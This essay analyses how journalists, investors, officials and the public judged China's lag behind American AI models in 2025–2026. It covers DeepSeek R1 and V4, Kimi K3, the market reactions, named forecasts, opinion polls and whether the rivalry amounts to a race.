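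### DeepSeek V4, April 2026

DeepSeek's own results put its long-awaited next major model, V4 Pro, only about two months behind the best American models. It was also cheap and could run on Huawei's chips, which seemed to threaten Nvidia more directly than R1 had. But Gordon (2026) writes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that V4 did not shock markets as much as its predecessor.

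CAISI's estimate of eight months followed in May. The press had not said in April that the American lead was over, so it had little to correct.

Mowshowitz lists ten events between R1 and K3 that might have become another "DeepSeek moment", including V4, several earlier Kimi and DeepSeek models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He thinks none of them fundamentally changed the situation. Most strong Chinese models did not cause a panic, though people who remember only R1 and K3 may think they all do.

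### Kimi K3, July 2026

Developers in Silicon Valley already knew Moonshot's earlier models, but few people expected the company to come so close to the frontier so soon. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. Gordon reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had thought a Chinese model approaching America's best was another six months away. Elon Musk had suggested that one would arrive in the first quarter of 2027.

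Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that there was a "noticeable gap in user experience", Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. But Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, wrote that Moonshot claimed to have "substantially outperformed" Sol, and raised the possibility that K3 was a "Mythos-level model". K3's clearest weakness turned out to be hacking, the skill Mythos was best known for.

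Axios changed its description of the American lead from day to day:

- On 16 July, in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), China "appears to be rapidly erasing" the lead. The article warns that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its ability.
- On 17 July, China had "just erased" the lead.
- On 18 July, in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), K3 had "all but erased" it.

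The best evidence in all three articles was the same Arena vote, so the stronger wording on the second day did not reflect a stronger result. An Associated Press report that Fortune (2026) carried on 18 July was more careful. It described the American industry as surprised but said only that K3 "appears to be catching up".

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, went almost as far as Axios in a paper called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his estimate that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". That estimate fits K3's short lag on Artificial Analysis' index, but not its longer lag on Epoch's. Fedasiuk sounded less certain in Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, where he said he did not think anybody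 "truly knows what's going on".

Officials disagreed too. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the news "concerning" and blamed American regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said America still led. The British and American hacking tests gave his claim some support a week later, but the broader indexes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol topped were better evidence.

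People who already followed Chinese models closely tended to be calmer, and Lambert and Mowshowitz both estimated a lag of several months. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called K3 "a very good model" and did not think distillation could explain its performance. But he warned that public benchmarks were becoming less useful and that frontier models still differed on very hard problems. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, which is a reason to give his praise more weight than his warning.

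None of these estimates needed much correction when Epoch updated its index in September. By then, people were arguing about how Moonshot had made K3 rather than how good it was.

### How much K3 moved the markets

On 17 July, the Nasdaq index fell by 1.4% and Nvidia by more than 2%. Shares fell further in Asia, where Taiwan's main index lost over 6%. Some headlines blamed K3, but Towfighi and Isidore mention several other causes. Oil prices had risen sharply after American attacks in Iran, which renewed fears of inflation. Chip shares had been falling since late June. Sameer Samana of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute said that markets "were just looking for any excuse to sell".

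The figures for American-listed chip shares support him. A leading index of them closed that Friday, the day after K3's release, 20% below its record high, but it fell only 1.6% that day. Friday's fall therefore accounts for about 1.3 of the 20 percentage points.

Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day Moonshot released K3. Mowshowitz also mentions this as a sign that another DeepSeek panic might be starting, but Towfighi and Isidore link the fall to reports that Google was delaying its own flagship model.

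The largest fall Gordon reports was in the Chinese company Z.ai, whose shares lost almost 30% in Hong Kong. If investors had mainly concluded that China was overtaking the United States, Z.ai should have held up better than Nvidia. Its fall makes more sense if they saw K3 as a better product from a direct competitor.

### Surprise and overcorrection

One explanation of these reactions starts from the leadership assumption and has four steps:

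1. People expect Chinese models to be far behind, so they pay little attention to them.
2. A Chinese model does much better than they expected on a prominent test.
3. They overcorrect and decide that the American lead has gone.
4. They then find an explanation, such as copying or smuggled chips, that lets them return to their old belief. The next strong Chinese model surprises them again.

Suppose that before K3's release someone expected a nine-month lag, then read the headlines and decided it was six weeks. If the true lag was about five months, their estimate went from about four months too long to about three and a half months too short, so the news made it only slightly more accurate.

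If the explanation is right, the strength of a reaction should depend on the difference between the expected lag and the apparent one, and the first claims should be stronger than later tests justify. People who follow Chinese AI closely should be less surprised than others. Explanations that restore the old belief should then appear and gain acceptance on weak evidence.

| Model | Lag people expected | Lag at release | Nvidia's fall |
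|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Probably a year or more | About 4 months | 17% |
| V4 Pro | 6 to 12 months | 6½ to 8 months | Nothing comparable |
| Kimi K3 | 6 to 12 months | 4 to 6 months | Just over 2% |

The expected lags are rough estimates. No survey measured expectations just before R1, but Chow reports that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The range for the other two models comes from Axios in July 2026 and may have differed slightly in April.

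R1 and K3 were about equally far behind the frontier, but Nvidia's share price fell about eight times as much after R1. The difference in expectations could explain this, but the models' similar lags could not. V4 is a weaker test because it met expectations but was also further behind than the other two, so both explanations predict a mild reaction.

The reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5 suggests that expectations matter as well as results. The model took the lead on Epoch's index in August 2025, when Chinese models were making little progress, so it should have reassured Americans if people reacted only to results. Mowshowitz nevertheless counts it, "in reverse", among the events that revived talk of China catching up, presumably because people had expected more from it.

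The first claims about R1 and K3 went beyond what later tests supported. The timing of news coverage can explain this without prejudice. Most journalists write about a new model on the day it comes out, when China's lag behind the US is shortest, and write very little while the lag is growing. Readers who judge China by these reports will think it is closer to the US than it usually is.

Familiarity seems to have reduced the surprise. Lambert, who had visited Moonshot, wrote in Interconnects that seeing its staff and culture made the result "less surprising". Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, thought K3 was roughly in line with the trend in Chinese progress, but predicted that people would treat it as a DeepSeek moment. Amodei and Musk, who are also well informed, were exceptions, as they had expected such a model later.

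Their forecasts may still have been sound. Both were about a Chinese model that could approach America's best, and whether K3 qualifies depends on the test. Amodei's date is close to late December, when scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. The claim that K3 had arrived six months early therefore depended partly on believing the headlines about how good it was.

The last step is the hardest to confirm. Explanations that could restore the old belief came quickly. Within two weeks of the release, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of breaking export controls by using Nvidia chips. At the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire pointed out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. Treating distillation or smuggled chips as the whole explanation without evidence would be a sign of bias, but mentioning them is not, because Chinese companies probably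 do distil American models and smugglers do bring chips into China.

In 2026 people expected a lag of six to 12 months, not the years they had expected before R1, so most of the correction had lasted. K3 also changed some minds, which the last step of the cycle does not predict. Kyle Chan of Brookings, for instance, concluded that it "puts to rest" the idea that Chinese models are good only because of distillation. The three releases therefore support the role of surprise, but give much less support to the idea of a cycle that always ends where it began.

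The explanation also assumes that people start with low expectations, which has not always been true. When Kai-Fu Lee published *AI Superpowers* in 2018, most people thought China was winning, according to Engelsberg Ideas. Anyone who believed that should have been disappointed by Chinese language models in 2023, when they were more than a year behind American ones.

### Other explanations

Some of the loudest reactions may have had little to do with surprise. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collects three lessons that prominent people drew from K3 in a day. Sacks blamed regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned how much American companies spend. Sacks, at least, had held his view for years. Michael saw the same habit in reactions to Sputnik and called it "personal axe-grinding". People with a cause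 benefit from calling a release a shock whether or not it surprised them, so their statements are weak evidence of what they had expected.

Low prices probably also strengthened the reactions to R1 and K3, because a cheap model threatens the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they probably weren't enough to cause a reaction on their own. The strength of the reaction did not follow price across the three releases. V4 Pro caused less alarm than K3, even though its output tokens cost less than a quarter as much. K3's price attracted attention partly because Fable 5 cost $50.

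Explaining the reactions by free availability has a similar weakness. DeepSeek published V4's weights too, and the reaction to K3 came ten days before Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights. R1's free app better explains the reaction to R1, but not the reactions to the other two. By 2026 the public already had plenty of free models that reasoned before answering, so another one was not a novelty.

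A few companies make up much of the American stock market's value, which helps explain why R1 seemed to shake the whole market. If one company makes up 7% of an index and loses 17% of its value, the index falls by about 1.2% even if no other share moves. Many pension savers own funds that track such indexes, so doubts about one chipmaker become national news. Concentration magnifies the effect of a fall in Nvidia's shares on the market, but it doesn't explain why investors began selling them.

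The best alternative explanation is that the models gave investors useful new information. Share prices depend on expected future profits, so rational investors would also react only to what they didn't expect. R1 was a good reason to think AI might need fewer chips, and K3 was a good reason to doubt that American companies could stay far ahead by outspending everyone else.

The timing after R1 counts against this, at least in its simple form. V3's costs had been public for a month and R1's results for a week, so investors who were watching closely had no reason to wait until 27 January. The quick recovery also suggests that investors overreacted, though later good news could have raised prices too. The big technology companies later increased their spending on AI, which Ji and Pedone report could exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Mowshowitz has raised another possibility, that prices fell in January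 2025 because some traders knew about Trump's policy announcements in advance.

### The same model under another name

If Mistral in Paris or an unknown start-up in California had released K3 with the same test results, price and plan to publish the weights, programmers would have had the same reasons to try it, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced the same pressure on their prices. A careful reader should also have estimated the same lag, because the test results would have been the same.

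Other differences in the reaction would have been reasonable. A French company can buy Nvidia's best chips, so a French K3 would have been no evidence about whether export controls work. The Chinese K3 was also more informative about efficiency, since Moonshot had limited access to chips. American officials have security concerns about China that they do not have about France. A stronger reaction to the Chinese model therefore does not by itself prove prejudice.

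The headline that China had erased America's lead is harder to defend. K3 won a vote on web pages but finished behind two competitors overall, so an accurate description would have been a strong newcomer in third place. A journalist would probably have described it that way if the Californian start-up had released it.

No release matches K3 closely enough to test this properly. Lambert considered Thinking Machines' Inkling, which came out the day before K3, strong but "not in the same class". xAI's Grok 4.5 is a closer match. It scored only slightly below K3 on Artificial Analysis' index and cost a third as much per task. Lambert ranked it just below K3 and wrote that its makers deserved "more credit", which suggests it had received less attention than its results justified.

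This fits the idea that people notice a model more when they expected its country to be behind. But xAI was already famous and had enormous data centres, so a strong model from the company was less surprising for reasons other than nationality. Grok 4.5 was also closed, so it could not undercut its American competitors in the same way.

Google's shares fell by 4% after reports that its next flagship model would be late, about twice as much as Nvidia's fell the day after K3 came out. The comparison is loose because the two companies are exposed to different risks, but American investors seem to have treated K3 much like other news about competition in the industry. Talk of a lost national lead came mostly from journalists and people in Washington, as it had after Sputnik in 1957.

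## Forecasts, polls and experiments on who leads

Headlines and share prices record how people reacted to a single model. Dated estimates by named people are a better record of what they believed, because readers can check them against later measurements. A claim about the present is a misjudgement if a later measurement contradicts it, but a failed forecast is not a misjudgement if it fitted the evidence when it was made.

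ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports a forecast by Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, that censorship made Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". DeepSeek's R1 proved it wrong in January 2025. The forecast had been reasonable when Baidu's Ernie Bot was China's best-known chatbot, because Ernie Bot struggled with basic mathematics and gave canned answers about Xi Jinping. But a model can refuse to discuss Xi and still learn to solve equations, which is what R1 did best.

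### Claims that China was years behind

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, appeared in Foreign Affairs in June 2023 and put Chinese language models "years, not months" behind American ones. Chinese researchers had told the three authors that the lag was at least two or three years. Chinese developers probably matched GPT-4, the best American model at the time, 14 months after its release, so the estimate was at least ten months too long.

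Much of the evidence in the Foreign Affairs article was sound. Journalists had been impressed that WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it reached that number by combining several models. Baidu had shown only recorded examples at Ernie Bot's launch. The article also reported that 17 Chinese models used Nvidia's chips and only three were built with Chinese ones. These facts showed that China depended on American technology, but they could not show that it was years behind, because a company can rely entirely on Nvidia and still be only four months behind.

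Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted Congress to regulate AI, and their article's main forecast was that China was not about to surge ahead. They were answering Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who had both warned that the United States could lose ground to China and had an interest in that conclusion. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The forecast has held for three and a half years, although the article misjudged how far China lagged behind.

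Ding had been sceptical since at least 2019. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described it as conventional wisdom that China was close to leading in AI, and reported that Ding thought the country's abilities were exaggerated. His view looks right in hindsight, given how Chinese language models performed in 2023.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has both overestimated and underestimated China. In 2017 he expected the United States to lead for five more years and China then to catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). That was a good forecast, but he also reportedly expected China to overtake the United States before long, which has not happened. After a trip to China he told TIME that the country was two to three years behind, an estimate that Analytics India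 Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* had reported by May 2024.

In November 2024, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China in AI. Mao and Patel (2024), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, report that he also thought Chinese companies had matched American hardware. That was wrong, since Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. He was more careful in a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, where he said that his earlier estimate had been wrong and that new Chinese models had caught up or were "very close behind".

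Schmidt, who had chaired a government commission on AI and national security, drew much the same advice from both estimates. When he thought China was years behind, he warned that it would catch up if Americans stopped pushing forward, and when he thought it was ahead, he complained that America didn't invest as China did. An estimate deserves extra checking when changing it doesn't change the speaker's advice.

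### Claims that China was months behind, or level

Kai-Fu Lee invests in Chinese start-ups and heads 01.AI, a Chinese developer, so he has a reason to speak well of Chinese AI. *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* (Snyder, 2019) reports that he said in January 2019 that China had taken the lead. In September 2024 he put the best Chinese language models six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15 months behind, NBC DFW reported. After R1's release, he told Mo and Wu of Reuters that China was probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some specific areas. R1 had matched o1-preview after a little over four months, so both later estimates were good despite his interest.

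Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). He was right, but "a matter of months" could mean two or eleven. President Trump's remark in June that "we are leading China by a lot" (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*) is vaguer still. Both men had an interest in an American lead, Hassabis as a competitor and Trump as president.

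Kimi K3 prompted claims of near parity between Chinese and US models. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 or 2% was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. His price ratio was wrong for K3, which cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5 and nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. DW also wrote that China had recently been "up to five years behind", far longer than any lag Epoch has measured since 2023.

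K3 had fallen from third place to ninth on Artificial Analysis' index by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. The article also said China appeared to be erasing the American lead.

| Date | Speaker | Claim about China | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years behind | Probably 14 months to match GPT-4 | Too long |
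| By May 2024 | Schmidt | Two to three years behind | 14 months at most | Too long |
| September 2024 | Lee | Six to nine months behind | 4 months to match o1-preview, 7 on average since 2023 | Close |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | Ahead | American models led | Too favourable |
| Early 2025 | Lee | Three months behind in some core technologies | About 4 months for R1 | Close |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | "A matter of months" behind | About 7 months or more | Right but vague |
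| June 2026 | Trump | Behind "by a lot" | About 4 to 6 months | Too vague to test |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, AEI | Nearly "a matter of weeks" behind | 6 weeks on one index, 4 to 6 months on another | Depends on the index |

The table omits Lee's 2019 claim because Epoch's figures for the lag start in 2023. Two of the eight claims clearly underestimated China and one clearly overestimated it. Fedasiuk's would be a second overestimate if Epoch's index is the better guide. These are prominent claims, not a random sample, so the count is weak evidence of which mistake is more common. The dates are more informative, because both claims that China was years behind came before R1, and the doubtful claims since then have mostly overestimated China.

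Philip Wong, an electrical engineer at Stanford, told a conference at the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions that China is "a bona fide good athlete" who will sometimes win. He warned against treating a single Chinese success as either a fluke or a sign of American collapse. This is sensible advice about technology in general, but it is slightly generous for language models, because no Chinese model has yet led Epoch's index.

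### Did a Chinese model take the lead in 2026?

In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones "on a major leaderboard", such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. In 2026 it graded the prediction correct. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) explains that the Chinese model K3 reached first place on Arena's web development leaderboard in July, but adds that this was not an overall or sustained lead.

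The same publisher, State of AI Report, had set a stricter standard before the result was known. It wrote in *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar", and that the result had to cover broad ability and survive routine updates to the leaderboard. The prediction failed by that standard, because K3's win covered one kind of programming and K3 never led Artificial Analysis' index.

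The original wording allows a grade of "hit", because Arena is a major leaderboard and web development is one of its boards. But "partial" would have been fairer, because readers who see only the word "hit" will think that a Chinese company took the lead in 2026. The publisher has graded 13 of its 69 predictions since 2018 as "partial", and regrading this one would only reduce its hits from 33 to 32.

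### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

Americans have overestimated rivals before. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. The estimate described what Soviet factories could produce if the government gave missiles priority. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the resulting "missile gap" in 1960. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates.

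An American spy satellite first returned usable film in August 1960, and the photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers by September 1961. Historians usually put the true number of operational missiles at about four, while the United States had dozens. Toner, Xiao and Ding cited the missile gap as a warning against overestimating China. The warning was fair, but they underestimated China instead.

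Japan's Fifth Generation project caused similar alarm in computing. Japan's trade ministry began the ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. The machines were meant to draw between 100 million and a billion logical conclusions a second, thousands of times more than existing computers could. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the computer industry. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold the kind of AI software the book recommended.

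The fear was reasonable, because Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in the newest memory chips. The Pentagon responded with its own programme, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. Japan spent roughly $400 million and built working prototypes, but few people used them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialised machines were not worth their cost, and the programs could not hold a conversation or reason about everyday life. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

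The missile gap was a misjudgement about whether weapons already existed, and a better camera settled it. The Fifth Generation was mainly a failed forecast, which nobody could have checked by observation in 1983 because the outcome depended on whether a research method would work.

### What the public believes

Most of the people in the table of estimates follow AI for a living. Ordinary Americans have a different view, but two polls from mid-2026 disagree about which country they think leads. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Futurism reports the American results of a poll by the British firm Public First, which came out the same month.

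| Answer | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads | 12% | 51% |
| China leads | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | not reported |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

The choice of answers explains part of the difference. Pew Research Center (2026) let people say that the countries were "about equally advanced", and it alternated the order of the first two answers so that neither country gained from coming first. If Public First offered no such option, people who thought the countries were level had to choose one or say they did not know. But this cannot explain why China's share was 12 points higher in Pew's poll, which gave people more ways to avoid choosing China. The most likely remaining causes are the wording of the questions and the way each pollster recruited respondents. Neither percentage is therefore a safe measure of American opinion on its own.

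Pew's result suggests that not all Americans take their country's lead for granted. Nearly three weeks before K3 came out, three times as many people put China ahead as put the United States ahead. The belief that the West leads may be held mainly by investors, officials and journalists, which would help explain why talk of a lost lead came mostly from them.

Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to say China was ahead, at 36%, but 16% of users put the United States ahead, compared with 9% of non-users. Views of China's position differed more by party, with 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans saying it was ahead. Pew asked about "developing artificial intelligence", and some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories, where China is stronger, rather than language models.

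Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. The other 85% did not necessarily expect China to win, since a person can lack confidence in any ten-year forecast.

Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The United States came out ahead in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself, and China came out ahead in the other 11, including close American allies. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (2026) describes a "clear majority" for China in each of the 11, but that seems too strong. Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts China's share at 40% or more in Canada, Britain and France, which can be the largest group without being a majority.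 In Germany only 23% put the United States ahead.

Public First did not poll in China, so these figures cannot show whether Chinese people share foreigners' high opinion of Chinese AI.

### Distrust and low opinions of ability

People may avoid a Chinese model for reasons other than its ability, such as because it censors some answers or because the Chinese government might see their data. In Public First's poll, people put China ahead in ability but trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones. Distrust did not always stop people from using a model. The Next Web reports that most people who distrusted American models used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's app still became the most downloaded in both major app stores.

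A survey by Artificial Analysis separates the reasons better. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports that 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to use Chinese models. More than half of the respondents would do so only if the model ran on computers outside Chinese control. That condition protects the user's data, though it would not remove censorship that the developer had trained into the weights. It cannot reflect a low opinion of the model, because the same weights give the same quality of answer wherever they run.

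Chinese users also judge a model's ability separately from which government might see their data. In an interview for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a graduate student called ChatGPT "powerful" but used DeepSeek because her data might otherwise reach the American government. When she complained about her university, she preferred ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out.

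Other polls measure only trust. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. Respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, among others, trusted China more than the United States to regulate AI. People can trust a government to regulate AI well without thinking its companies build the best models, so these results are not evidence about who leads.

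### Experiments that change the label

Unlike polls, an experiment that changes only the country label can separate the effect of a country's name from everything else people know about its products. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which a model tried to change participants' opinions through conversation. The label had no significant effect on how far participants changed their minds, although the researchers had expected people to resist a model they believed was Chinese.

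The researchers also measured functionality trust, which is confidence that the model works well, and human-like trust, which is the kind one might have in a person. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust before the conversation began but had no significant effect on functionality trust. Participants were warier of a Chinese model but did not think it less capable, as one would expect if they distrusted the Chinese government.

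The result counts against the idea that people automatically rate Chinese technology lower, but a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. The experiment also measured persuasion and trust and did not ask people to grade the quality of an answer, and a model can be persuasive without being good at mathematics or programming.

Little research addressed the question until recently. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, and their list of topics has no category for a product's country of origin. Only about 31 of the studies used survey experiments, and about eight analysed news coverage. The review ended in March 2025, two months after R1's release, so it could have included little work on DeepSeek. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) has since studied the subject among users of DeepSeek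 and ChatGPT in China.

A better experiment would have people grade identical answers, labelled at random as the work of an American, a Chinese or a French company's model. Some answers would be about mathematics and programming, where censorship is irrelevant, and some about history and politics. Participants would also say whether they would use the model and trust the company with their data. The number of people needed for each label is roughly:

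n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations of the ratings. The other numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a small difference of 0.2, n is 392 people per label, so three labels would take about 1,200 people.

If the Chinese label lowered the ratings of mathematical answers and the French one did not, the most likely cause would be a low opinion of Chinese ability, although dislike of China might also affect the ratings. If both foreign labels lowered them, Americans would be favouring their own products. If people rated the answers the same but were less willing to use the model, the cause would be distrust.

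The participants should include journalists, investors and officials, because their judgements affect markets and policy. Researchers could show them K3's real test results, attributed to either a French or a Chinese company, and ask each participant to write a headline and estimate the lag in months.

An analysis of press coverage could test the same thing outside the laboratory. It would compare articles about a Chinese model with articles about an American model with similar scores and a similar release date, such as K3 and Grok 4.5. Reviewers would read the articles with company and country names removed. They would record how often journalists mentioned copying, low cost or a national lead, and whether each claim about ability matched the test results available on the day of publication. Counting hostile words alone would not be enough, because some accusations against Chinese companies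 are probably true.

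## The idea of a race and the policies argued from it

People in Washington who worry about losing the US lead in AI often describe it as a race. In clips included in Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), President Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "trailing substantially" in AI, and his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

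A measured lag between American and Chinese AI matters politically because people call the rivalry a race, which implies that being overtaken would be a disaster. A six-month lag is a reason to drop safety rules or restrict chip sales only if that is true.

### What makes a contest a race

A race has four conditions:

- At least two parties compete.
- They pursue the same goal.
- There is a finish, after which the result is settled.
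- Coming first is worth much more than coming second.

The American and Soviet programmes to land people on the Moon met all four. Other contests that people call races usually have no finish:

| Contest | Example | Finish | Value of coming second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Landing people on the Moon | The first landing | Small |
| Arms race | American and Soviet missiles | None | A smaller arsenal can still deter an attack |
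| Commercial competition | Smartphones | None | Often large profits |
| Rivalry | American and Chinese influence in Asia | None | Depends on the issue |

Whether the rivalry is called a race, an arms race or ordinary competition affects policy. Losing a month near the end of a race may decide the result, while a company that loses a month in ordinary competition loses some sales. In an arms race, both sides may gain by agreeing to stop, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited some of their missiles in 1972.

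### Do the United States and China meet the conditions?

AI development has more than enough competitors for a race, although they are companies and not countries. It is less clear that they share a goal. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Several American developers are openly pursuing it, but Transformer reports that Trump's advisers are divided. Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks thinks America will have won when "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sacks is describing commercial competition, in which a country can win customers and lose them again. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks America's claim to lead may depend on how one defines the competition.

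AGI would make a poor finish line even if everyone were heading for it, because there is no agreed definition of it. Leach (2026) notes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work and Google by human cognitive abilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few people think AGI already exists. If those few are right, the first company to reach it gained no lasting dominance. Anyone who still believes in a race would then have to make superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, the finish line instead.

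Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, give the name "dominance doctrine" to the belief that first place is worth a great deal. It has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research itself, so progress speeds up.
2. The leader reaches this stage first and moves too far ahead for anyone to catch up.
3. The leader's AI develops weapons and defences that no rival can match.
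4. The leader can then disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them.

A short lag could matter a great deal if AI research were automated. Suppose a follower is six months behind and automation makes research ten times faster. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader has spent six months at the new speed and made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old speed. The lag is still six months, but the gap in ability is ten times as large.

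The example assumes that the leader has enough chips to keep up the faster pace and that the follower learns nothing from the leader, though distillation or espionage could shorten the lag. It is a further assumption that the lead would bring military dominance. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from an opponent with superintelligence. Dominance for whoever is first is therefore possible but speculative, and without it the contest is an ordinary rivalry.

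### The argument that America is racing alone

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a race with China to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and largely agree with it. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify racing.

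Part of the evidence against a state-led Chinese race to AGI comes from policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national target. A Transformer article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote adds that the government's AI+ initiative does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led race would probably require.

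In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the programme that built the first atomic bombs, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such ideas were gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

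The evidence about computing power is the most convincing. A government might leave AGI out of a public plan to keep it secret, but it could hardly take over thousands of companies' chips without anyone noticing. Transformer also points out that Z.ai had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That is weaker evidence, because Chinese companies have less money to spend whatever their aims.

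China set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it could meet that goal through factories and robots, without building AGI. Chinese companies have been more explicit about AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they are pursuing it, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba has made it its primary objective. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, agree that American companies focus too narrowly on AGI, but object that China has "by no means de-emphasized" it.

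Chinese priorities may also have changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

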